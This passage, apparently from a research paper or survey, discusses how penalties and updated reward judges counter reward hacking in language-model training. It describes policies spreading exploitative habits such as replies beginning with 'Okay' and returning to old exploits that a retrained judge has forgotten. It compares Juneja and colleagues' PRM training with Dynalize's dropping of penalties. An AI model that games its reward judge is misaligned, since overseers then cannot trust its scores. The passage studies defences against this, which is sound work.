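The penalties raised the best scores and prevented most of the later decline. They also improved results with the retrained reward model. But the method can only address habits that are already visible. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty covered them.

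An updated judge also has to keep detecting exploits that the policy has abandoned. If it trains only on the latest solutions, its data no longer includes old exploits. Later updates may then undo what it learned about them, and the policy can start using them again. Juneja and colleagues guard against this by training their PRM on errors from past generators as well as the current one, though their ablations do not isolate the effect. Dynalize instead drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it. This keeps the list of penalties short, but if the penalized behaviour returns, the large model has to identify it again.
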